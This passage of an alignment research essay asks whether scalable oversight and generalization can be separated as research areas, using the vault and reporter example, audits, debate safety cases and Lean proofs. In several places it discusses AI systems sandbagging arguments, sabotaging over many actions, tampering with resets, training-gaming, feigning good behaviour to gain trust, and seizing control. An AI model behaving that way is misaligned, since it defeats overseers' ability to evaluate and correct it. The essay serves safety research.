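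Latent knowledge is a problem for the first two claims. An agent may know some things only because it has seen many examples, as an experienced researcher knows which experiments are promising. An argument that sets out such knowledge in checkable steps might be enormously long, or impossible to construct. The agent could also hold back good arguments so that training doesn't reinforce them, and Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out.

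The fourth claim makes some errors tolerable. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.1 percent of them are bad, and sabotage takes at least ten bad actions. If the bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But the company would see the same 0.1 percent average if 999 runs were perfect and every action in the thousandth was bad. The error rate therefore has to stay low within each run, not just on average. The runs also have to be isolated from each other, or bad actions could add up to sabotage over several runs. The reset is meant to isolate them, though Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with it, or that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating.

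They don't think anyone can make a strong case along these lines with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly for mostly trying to justify a finished system. In industries with long experience of safety cases, engineers use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

### Retraining while the system works

The third and fourth claims both depend on the setting that Christiano described in *Low stakes alignment*, in which no small number of decisions matters much. His definition uses three quantities. Let *ρ* be the most that any single decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions the AI makes before developers can retrain it on the latest data, and *T* the total number of decisions. The goal is for the AI to lose no more, compared with an aligned system, than some constant times:

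*ρk*√*T*

Suppose each decision puts a $100 stone at risk and developers retrain after every ten decisions. Leaving out the constant, the allowed loss over 10,000 decisions is 100 × 10 × 100, or $100,000, which is 10 percent of the value at risk. Over a million decisions it is $1 million, or 1 percent, and the share keeps shrinking as the AI makes more decisions. Mathematicians have proved bounds like this only for models simpler than neural networks, and Christiano's reasons for expecting something similar from neural networks are informal.

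Retraining therefore removes most of the weak assumption, because developers don't have to predict how the system will behave in new cases if they can wait to see what it does and then correct it. Retraining doesn't remove the strong assumption, because the calculation assumes an objective that scores every decision correctly. Christiano preferred the low-stakes problem to a vaguer one called "outer alignment" partly because the vaguer one might have tempted him to assume good generalization and neglect "how models generalize from questions we can evaluate to those we can't". He considered that a core issue, inseparable from the rest of the search for a good objective.

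Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano wrote that even in a world where every big change had to happen in thousands of tiny steps, AI could do great damage if people understood none of the steps.

### Random audits

Another reply is that people don't have to judge everything if they judge a random sample. Suppose auditors examine 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and find nothing wrong. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.001, so the auditors can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. They don't need a theory of how the system works, provided that it can't tell which decisions they will examine and that later decisions come from the same mixture of cases.

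But the calculation covers only failures that auditors can recognize. If they notice half of all failures, the same clean record shows only that the true rate is below about 0.2 percent. If they can't detect some kind of theft at all, they would record 3,000 clean audits whether it happened every night or never. Auditors can catch more failures by examining each audited case more thoroughly than would be practical for every case. For example, if a careful inspection of the stone would expose a fake that the video hides, an audit that includes the inspection covers that kind of theft too.

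Christiano used random sampling for a related purpose in *Learning the prior* (2020). Suppose a planner has a large set of questions about the coming years. People forecast the answers to a random sample of those questions, and a model learns to predict what they would say about the others. Because people do the generalizing from past to future, the model only has to generalize to more questions from the same set.

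In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that even this leaves room for rare catastrophic answers. Suppose people answer 1,000 questions for training and the model then answers 10,000 more. If the model gives a catastrophic answer at random once in 10,000 times, it has about a 90 percent chance of giving none during training and about a 63 percent chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that sampling can only put a bound on the average quality of the answers. To put the failure rate below one in a million, an audit would have to check about 3 million cases and find no failures.

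Another reader asked Christiano whether the plan depends on AI assistants' generalization if people use them to make the forecasts and the assistants were trained on the old questions. Christiano answered that developers should also train the assistants on the new questions, or train separate ones. This keeps the generalization assumption weak only if someone can evaluate the assistants' work on the new questions.

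### Checking every output

In some fields, overseers can check all of a system's work instead of a sample. For example, people and AI systems can write mathematical proofs in the programming language Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. If the proof passes and the checker has no bugs, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, regardless of whether the prover was honest or how it behaved on earlier theorems.

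This removes both kinds of assumption about the prover. A superhuman system could produce a proof that no mathematician understands, and people could still rely on the theorem. Lean's checker works equally well on proofs far beyond human reach because its designers wrote down the rules, so it has no training data to generalize from. The simulated judge in the debate safety case also looks at every output, but it does have to generalize from training data.

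A formal statement can be proved and still leave out something people care about. A proof that a lock's software never opens the door without the right code doesn't cover a thief who comes through the wall. To prove that the diamond is safe, someone would have to define "diamond" and "safe" in terms of the atoms in the room or the predictor's own variables, and finding that definition is the translation problem the reporter was supposed to solve. Buhl and colleagues say people can probably verify many outputs directly in fields like mathematics, but they turn to debate because they also want answers to questions that nobody can verify directly.

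Joe Carlsmith draws the boundary in a similar place in the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He is most hopeful about automating alignment research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods. He is more worried about conceptual work, such as judging whether an overall safety strategy makes sense, where people can only think and argue and have a poor record of reaching agreement that way.

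### Generalization without room for mistakes

Retraining and audits are also limited because both require people to let failures happen and then examine them. The next essay in Carlsmith's series treats this as the central difficulty, which he calls "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers need an AI to turn down any real chance to escape human control, but they can't give it such a chance to see whether it will. They have to train and test it in safe situations and rely on the result in dangerous ones.

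This problem is distinct from the one in the vault, as a few examples show.

| | People can afford to let it happen | People can't afford to let it happen |
|---|---|---|
| **People can judge the result** | A thief takes a cheap stone in full view | An AI openly seizes its company's computers |
| **People can't judge the result** | An undetectable theft of a cheap stone | An AI ruins safety research too subtly for anyone to notice |

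Anyone could recognize an AI openly seizing power as bad behavior, so relying on an AI not to attempt it doesn't require assuming that good behavior generalizes to cases people can't judge. But a seizure would still differ from the cases people have checked, because they have checked only safe ones. Retraining and audits work well only when people can recognize bad behavior and the situation resembles those they have checked.

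Carlsmith doesn't think such a leap is hopeless. He imagines an AI that never meets fans of the Miami Dolphins, a football team, during training. The AI can press a button to get more computing power, which would help with almost any task, but its developers don't want it to. They could train it with other people, hold out the fans of three other teams, and then test whether it avoids pressing the button the first time it meets those fans. If it does, it will probably behave the same way with Dolphins fans. This inference is good because the groups of fans are so similar, but Carlsmith concedes that the change from safe to dangerous situations may not resemble any change that people can test beforehand.

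It also fails if the AI is behaving well only so that it will be trusted with more, and Carlsmith considers ruling this out the hardest part of the problem. Scalable oversight would help with accurate evaluation in safe situations, but that is only the first of his four steps. Overall, he writes, developers need "a mature science of AI generalization".

Rehearsal can also be applied to answers that people can't judge. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. Carlsmith proposes training an AI on level 1 and testing it on level 2, to learn whether training on the problems people can grade is likely to work at level 3. The test gives some evidence, but relying on it assumes that the step to level 3 will go like the step from level 1 to level 2. A human simulator would do very well at level 2, where good physicists are right, so the test wouldn't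 show that it would go wrong at level 3.

### Which reading survives

On the weak reading, almost all scalable oversight rests on a generalization assumption. Amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling all use trained models in cases that no person has judged, and so does the debate safety case, even though it evaluates every action. The exception is a check like Lean's, which covers every output and involves no trained judge. Still, this is a minor objection to oversight, because people make the same kind of assumption about light bulbs, and where stakes are low they can measure how reliable the assumption is and correct the system when it fails.

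The strong reading, that every scheme must generalize from cases people can judge to cases they can't, is false. A scheme avoids this if people with help can judge every case that matters, or if the system gives no answer where they can't. Debate and amplification were designed to bring about that situation. Whether they can is an open question that depends on the judges and the arguments, so pointing out that every scheme generalizes somewhere doesn't settle it.

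But a company that avoids the strong assumption can't use what its AI knows where no argument would convince a judge. The company also needs some reason to believe that its judges are right about questions with no known answers, and it can test them only on questions with known answers. So even if its AI never has to generalize from one kind of question to the other, the company may have to when it decides whether to trust the judges.

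## What this means for sorting research into two sides

Oversight work and generalization work overlap if a company may have to rely on generalization to decide whether to trust its judges. How much that matters depends on what people use the division for. They might use it to classify every project, find problems that nobody is working on, choose tests for a method, or decide who works on what.

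### When the reporter changes sides

Work on the reporter counts as oversight if people sort research by its purpose, and as generalization if they sort it by what makes it hard, although the problem is the same either way.

Whether eliciting latent knowledge counts as an oversight problem or a generalization problem hardly matters for filing research. A library can shelve a history of medicine under history or under medicine, and readers will find it if the librarians are consistent. Two headings wouldn't cover everything anyway. For example, several AI systems could cause harm through their interactions, even if people evaluated each one correctly and each behaved as it did in training. Some lists of research problems aren't meant to be complete. Members of Anthropic's Alignment Science team each described open problems they thought important for *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety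 Research Directions*, and the editors grouped the results afterwards.

For the other uses, the rule makes a difference.

| Use | If the reporter counts as oversight work | If it counts as generalization work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding gaps | People notice that evaluators lack certain facts | People notice that nobody knows which reporter training will produce |
| Choosing tests | Check whether judges with the reporter approve fewer bad plans | Check whether the reporter is right about thefts that fooled its labelers |
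| Dividing labor | It goes to people who study judges and debates | It goes to people who study training and the insides of networks |

A reporter can do well on one test and fail another. Suppose there are 120 thefts, and a careful viewer could catch 100 of them, but no viewer could catch the other 20. Hurried judges catch 60 on their own and 100 with the help of a human simulator that imitates a careful viewer. Their success rate rises from 50 to 83 percent, which looks like excellent oversight, but they still miss all 20 of the thefts that ELK is about.

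### Honesty as a separate entry

Of the nine research directions Hubinger lists in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the closest to ELK is "introspective honesty", which he lists separately from scalable oversight and generalization science. Models often don't reveal important facts about their goals, intentions and latent knowledge, and Hubinger expects this to get worse as alignment becomes harder to evaluate. Many people hope a model's written reasoning will reveal these facts. Hubinger thinks this may work when the model has to write them down to do its task, but that it could work in general only through "an accident of generalization". He would rather train models to report honestly on themselves.

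Training a model to report its intentions and feelings goes beyond the plain factual questions of the 2021 report, but it raises the same difficulty. The model's reports are meant for overseers, and developers can reward only the ones they can check. Giving honesty its own entry lets a researcher work on it without first deciding which side it belongs to, but a list doesn't show how its entries depend on each other. Without progress in generalization science, nobody will know whether a model that reports honestly on the goals people can check also reports honestly on the rest.

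Other entries in Hubinger's list also mix the two sides. "One-shotting alignment" means creating a training setup that developers can trust even when they can't evaluate the model it produces. The setup would use a lot of AI-assisted oversight, and the evidence that it generalizes well would come mostly from "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in ways they know how to detect. Hubinger also describes interpretability as a route to "cognitive oversight", which means overseeing a model's thinking. He expects overseeing a model's behavior to get harder with scale, but sees no fundamental reason why overseeing its thinking must. Truth probes are a simple tool for cognitive oversight, and the experiments with them found that many generalize badly.

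### Bets that fail together

The three categories in *Returning to ARC* are shaping generalization, preventing malicious behavior and detecting misalignment. Christiano uses them to argue that the field's projects are less varied than they look, because those within a category tend to fail for the same reason.

People who try to shape how models generalize adjust the details of training, which only works if the result is sensitive to those details. But very capable models might end up "training-gaming" (pursuing whatever behavior training is most likely to reinforce) however developers set things up. In that case, none of these adjustments would work.

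Many methods for preventing malicious behavior could also fail at about the same time. Even optimists usually expect them to stop working once humans, relying on advice they can't trust, cannot recognize malicious behavior when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen. Detection might still work then, but a developer who detected misalignment would need some way to respond. The obvious responses are to put more effort into the other two categories, which may have stopped working, or to slow AI development, which Christiano expects to become harder the longer it goes on.

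This matters to someone choosing what to fund. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 50 percent chance that the details of training matter enough. If they do, each project that adjusts them has a 60 percent chance of success, and if they don't, every such project fails. With four of these projects, the chance that at least one succeeds is 48.7 percent, and a fifth raises it only to 49.5 percent. If the fifth project instead didn't depend on the details of training, it would raise the chance to 53.8 percent, even with only a 10 percent chance of success. Christiano makes a similar argument for ARC's approach, which he thinks would probably work even if competitive training always led to training-gaming.

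The reporter could go in any of the three categories. Its answers would help people detect tampering, and an honest reporter would also help with prevention by giving people advice they could trust. But if developers hope to get an honest reporter by labeling easy nights and adjusting the training, they are relying on shaping generalization, and the reporter will probably fail when other methods of that kind fail. A funder who counted it as prevention would overestimate how widely they had spread their money.

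A reporter derived from a full explanation of how the predictor works would fit none of the three categories. Christiano's main exception to his scheme is interpretability research ambitious enough to train against, which he considers close to ARC's own plan.

One commenter objected that most alignment work consists of building training environments loosely associated with good behavior. Such work fits the scheme only if it counts as "shaping generalization", and then the category includes nearly everything. Christiano replied that he does count it. This preserves the claim that most research fits the scheme, but makes the category so broad that it is harder to believe everything in it will fail together.

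### The default view

In *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* (January 2023), the AI researcher David Krueger sketched what he took to be the field's "default view", though he disagreed with much of it. According to this view, either inner alignment matters more than outer alignment, or the distinction is a bad one and what matters is generalizing correctly. In both cases, the view holds that scalable oversight is the only useful kind of outer alignment research left.

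The default view has no obvious place for a regularizer that favors the direct translator. A regularizer is part of the training objective, so designing one is outer alignment work in the traditional sense, but it doesn't make any overseer stronger. A commenter said, and Krueger agreed, that generalizing correctly depends partly on outer alignment, because it requires objectives that address how people want an AI to generalize. Someone using the default view to find gaps could therefore miss the kind of solution that Christiano and colleagues spent half of their report looking for.

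Krueger worried mainly that the argument for scalable oversight can be circular. People conclude that a system is safe because the assistant that helped them evaluate it was safe, but nobody has shown how to build the first safe assistant. A reporter could be that assistant, and oversight would then depend on solving the generalization problem. The default view puts that problem first but treats oversight as a separate, less important task.

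Another commenter on the post thought that alignment researchers should mostly leave superhuman supervision to companies, which will have strong commercial reasons to pursue it once it becomes tractable. A researcher who accepted this argument and classified the reporter as an oversight problem would stop working on the reporter. But companies probably have much less reason to care whether they have built a direct translator or a human simulator, since their customers can't tell the two apart on the questions where they differ.

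### Why keep two sides

Oversight and generalization can fail separately, and fixing one may not help with the other. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* gives the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. People can see that the model has misbehaved, and it is capable of behaving well, but developers still struggle to make it do so reliably. More accurate evaluation wouldn't solve that. In contrast, an AI that has learned to approve every timing bug its engineer misses has learned exactly what its training rewarded, so correcting it requires a better grader.

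The two failures also call for different evidence. To look for bad evaluations, a developer can have experts relabel a sample of the training cases. Relabeling won't reveal that a model generalizes badly from correct labels, so to look for that failure the developer has to test the model on cases that training didn't cover.

An OpenAI project that Leike describes in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows how oversight and generalization problems can get mixed up. People inserted bugs into code, and a model learned to write criticism pointing them out. It became much better at finding inserted bugs. People then used its criticism to judge code written by a model, some of which failed tests because of mistakes the model had made itself. Their accuracy rose on average, but not by enough to rule out chance.

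Noise may be the whole explanation. But if the criticism really helped very little, the critic may have been bad at finding bugs that nobody had inserted, which would be a generalization failure. Or it may have found them and the judges made poor use of its criticism, which would be an oversight failure. Researchers can't tell which happened from the judges' accuracy alone. They would have to count how many of the natural bugs the critic found, and separately check how judges responded when its criticism was right.

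The division can also stop people from crediting a result to the wrong side. In the comments on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, one reader cited an experiment in which people working with an AI assistant outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, and took it as encouraging evidence that each generation of AI can help people supervise the next. Another reader asked how the assistant had been trained. If it had been trained on experts' labels, its ability to supply expert knowledge was unsurprising. If not, the second reader guessed that the model was imitating knowledgeable people whose writing was in its training data. That would be an interesting fact about generalization, but it wouldn't help much with overseeing superhuman systems, because no superhuman experts have written anything for a model to imitate. A follow-up study of the experiment gave a simpler explanation,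 that people and models could correctly answer different questions.

### Why drop the division

A working scheme usually needs both oversight and generalization, which is why Radhakrishnan and colleagues wanted to treat them as a single research direction. OpenAI's 2023 plan for aligning superhuman AI, quoted in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, already presented them as two parts of one training signal. Leike's talk combines them in a similar way. To train an AI that does alignment research, he would start with examples of people doing it, then have people evaluate the AI's research, and then add AI assistants and whatever weak-to-strong generalization he could get.

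If separate teams work on the two sides, each could reasonably leave a necessary test to the other. Suppose one team gives judges a reporter that always answers honestly, because researchers who know the answers supply them, and finds that the judges reach the right verdict 95 percent of the time. A second team trains reporters on some topics and finds that they answer 90 percent of questions on other topics honestly. Both results are good, but neither team has tested a trained reporter on the questions the judges need it for, which are the ones they can't answer themselves.

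The alignment team at UK AISI, the institute behind the debate safety case, describes a more general version of this problem in its research agenda. When researchers can't easily tell which problems are most critical, they choose ones that are theoretically appealing or easy to experiment on, and neglect others that matter to the system as a whole. They might neglect testing a reporter on questions with no known answers for this reason, since it is neither appealing nor easy.

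*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* criticizes a related division for different reasons. It argues against the plan of writing an objective that captures what people want almost perfectly, then making the AI care only about that objective. According to the post, people don't need an objective that a smart agent could safely optimize, and finding one seems harder than the entire alignment problem.

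The vault is similar. Its owner could manage without a favorable inductive bias if they had correct labels for every kind of night that matters. They could also manage with labels for only ordinary nights if their training method reliably favored the direct translator. Asking one team to perfect the labels and another to perfect the generalization would demand more than the owner needs. A good enough combination of the two would suffice, but teams working separately would have trouble finding it.

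### Three repairs

One way to repair the division is to sort failures instead of projects. A failure belongs to oversight if the AI learned a bad rule because its evaluations rewarded that rule, and to generalization if it learned a bad rule even though the evaluations were correct. The reporter then doesn't have to be assigned permanently to either side, and developers can tell from the label what to fix.

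This works well after an experiment in which researchers know the right answers. It is less useful to the vault's owner, who won't know that the reporter has failed, let alone why. Some failures will also fit both labels. Carlsmith notes that rewarding an AI for lies or undetected cheating may give it motives that generalize dangerously, though it is unclear which flaws in training lead to which dangers. An AI that learned to cheat from a grader's mistakes might lie occasionally, or it might do something much worse that no grader rewarded.

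A second way to fix the sorting is to let either side include the other. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith's central problem is getting an AI to generalize safely to situations too dangerous to test, and evaluating its behavior accurately is one of five smaller challenges that make this harder. His previous essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, instead lists the study of how AI systems generalize among the ways to evaluate their research. Both arrangements make sense, because accurate evaluation helps people build an AI that generalizes safely, and they can judge an AI's work better if they know how it generalizes.

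Nesting is useful for planning because it shows which parts depend on which. Carlsmith writes that he used to find it hard to picture what solving alignment would involve, and that breaking the problem into related parts made it easier. But the arrangement changes with the plan, so no single nesting describes the whole field. A plan can also have several layers. For example, a debate might rely on a reporter's generalization and supply rewards for a planner, and developers would then have to worry about how the planner generalizes.

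The third repair is to treat the two sides as questions that everyone has to answer about every proposal. The oversight question is who can tell good behavior from bad, and where they make mistakes. The generalization question is what has to generalize to cases that nobody could judge.

| Proposal | Who can tell, and where they go wrong | What has to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| A reporter trained on easy nights | Viewers, who are wrong about undetectable thefts | Honest answers, from thefts people can see to thefts they can't |
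| A critic trained on inserted bugs | Whoever inserted the bug, who may not know of others | Skill at finding bugs, from inserted ones to natural ones |
| Debate with a simulated judge | Human judges, who may be wrong where nobody knows the answer | The judge's accuracy, from fields with known answers to fields without |
| A proof checked in Lean | The checker, though the statement may leave out what people care about | Nothing about the prover |

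This repair is the best of the three for finding gaps, because an empty or implausible cell is a gap. It also works for the reporter, since both questions have a real answer in the reporter's row. "Nothing" is an acceptable answer, so the questions don't assume that every scheme depends on generalization in the same way.

A list of questions doesn't assign anyone to answer them, though, and people in a hurry can fill in each cell vaguely. UK AISI proposes organizing research around sketches of safety cases, so that different people can work on different claims in parallel. For the vault, one claim would be that a model that answers honestly about thefts people can see also answers honestly about thefts they can't. Whoever worked on that claim would need to know how the judges go wrong in order to choose the test cases, and how training works in order to explain the results.
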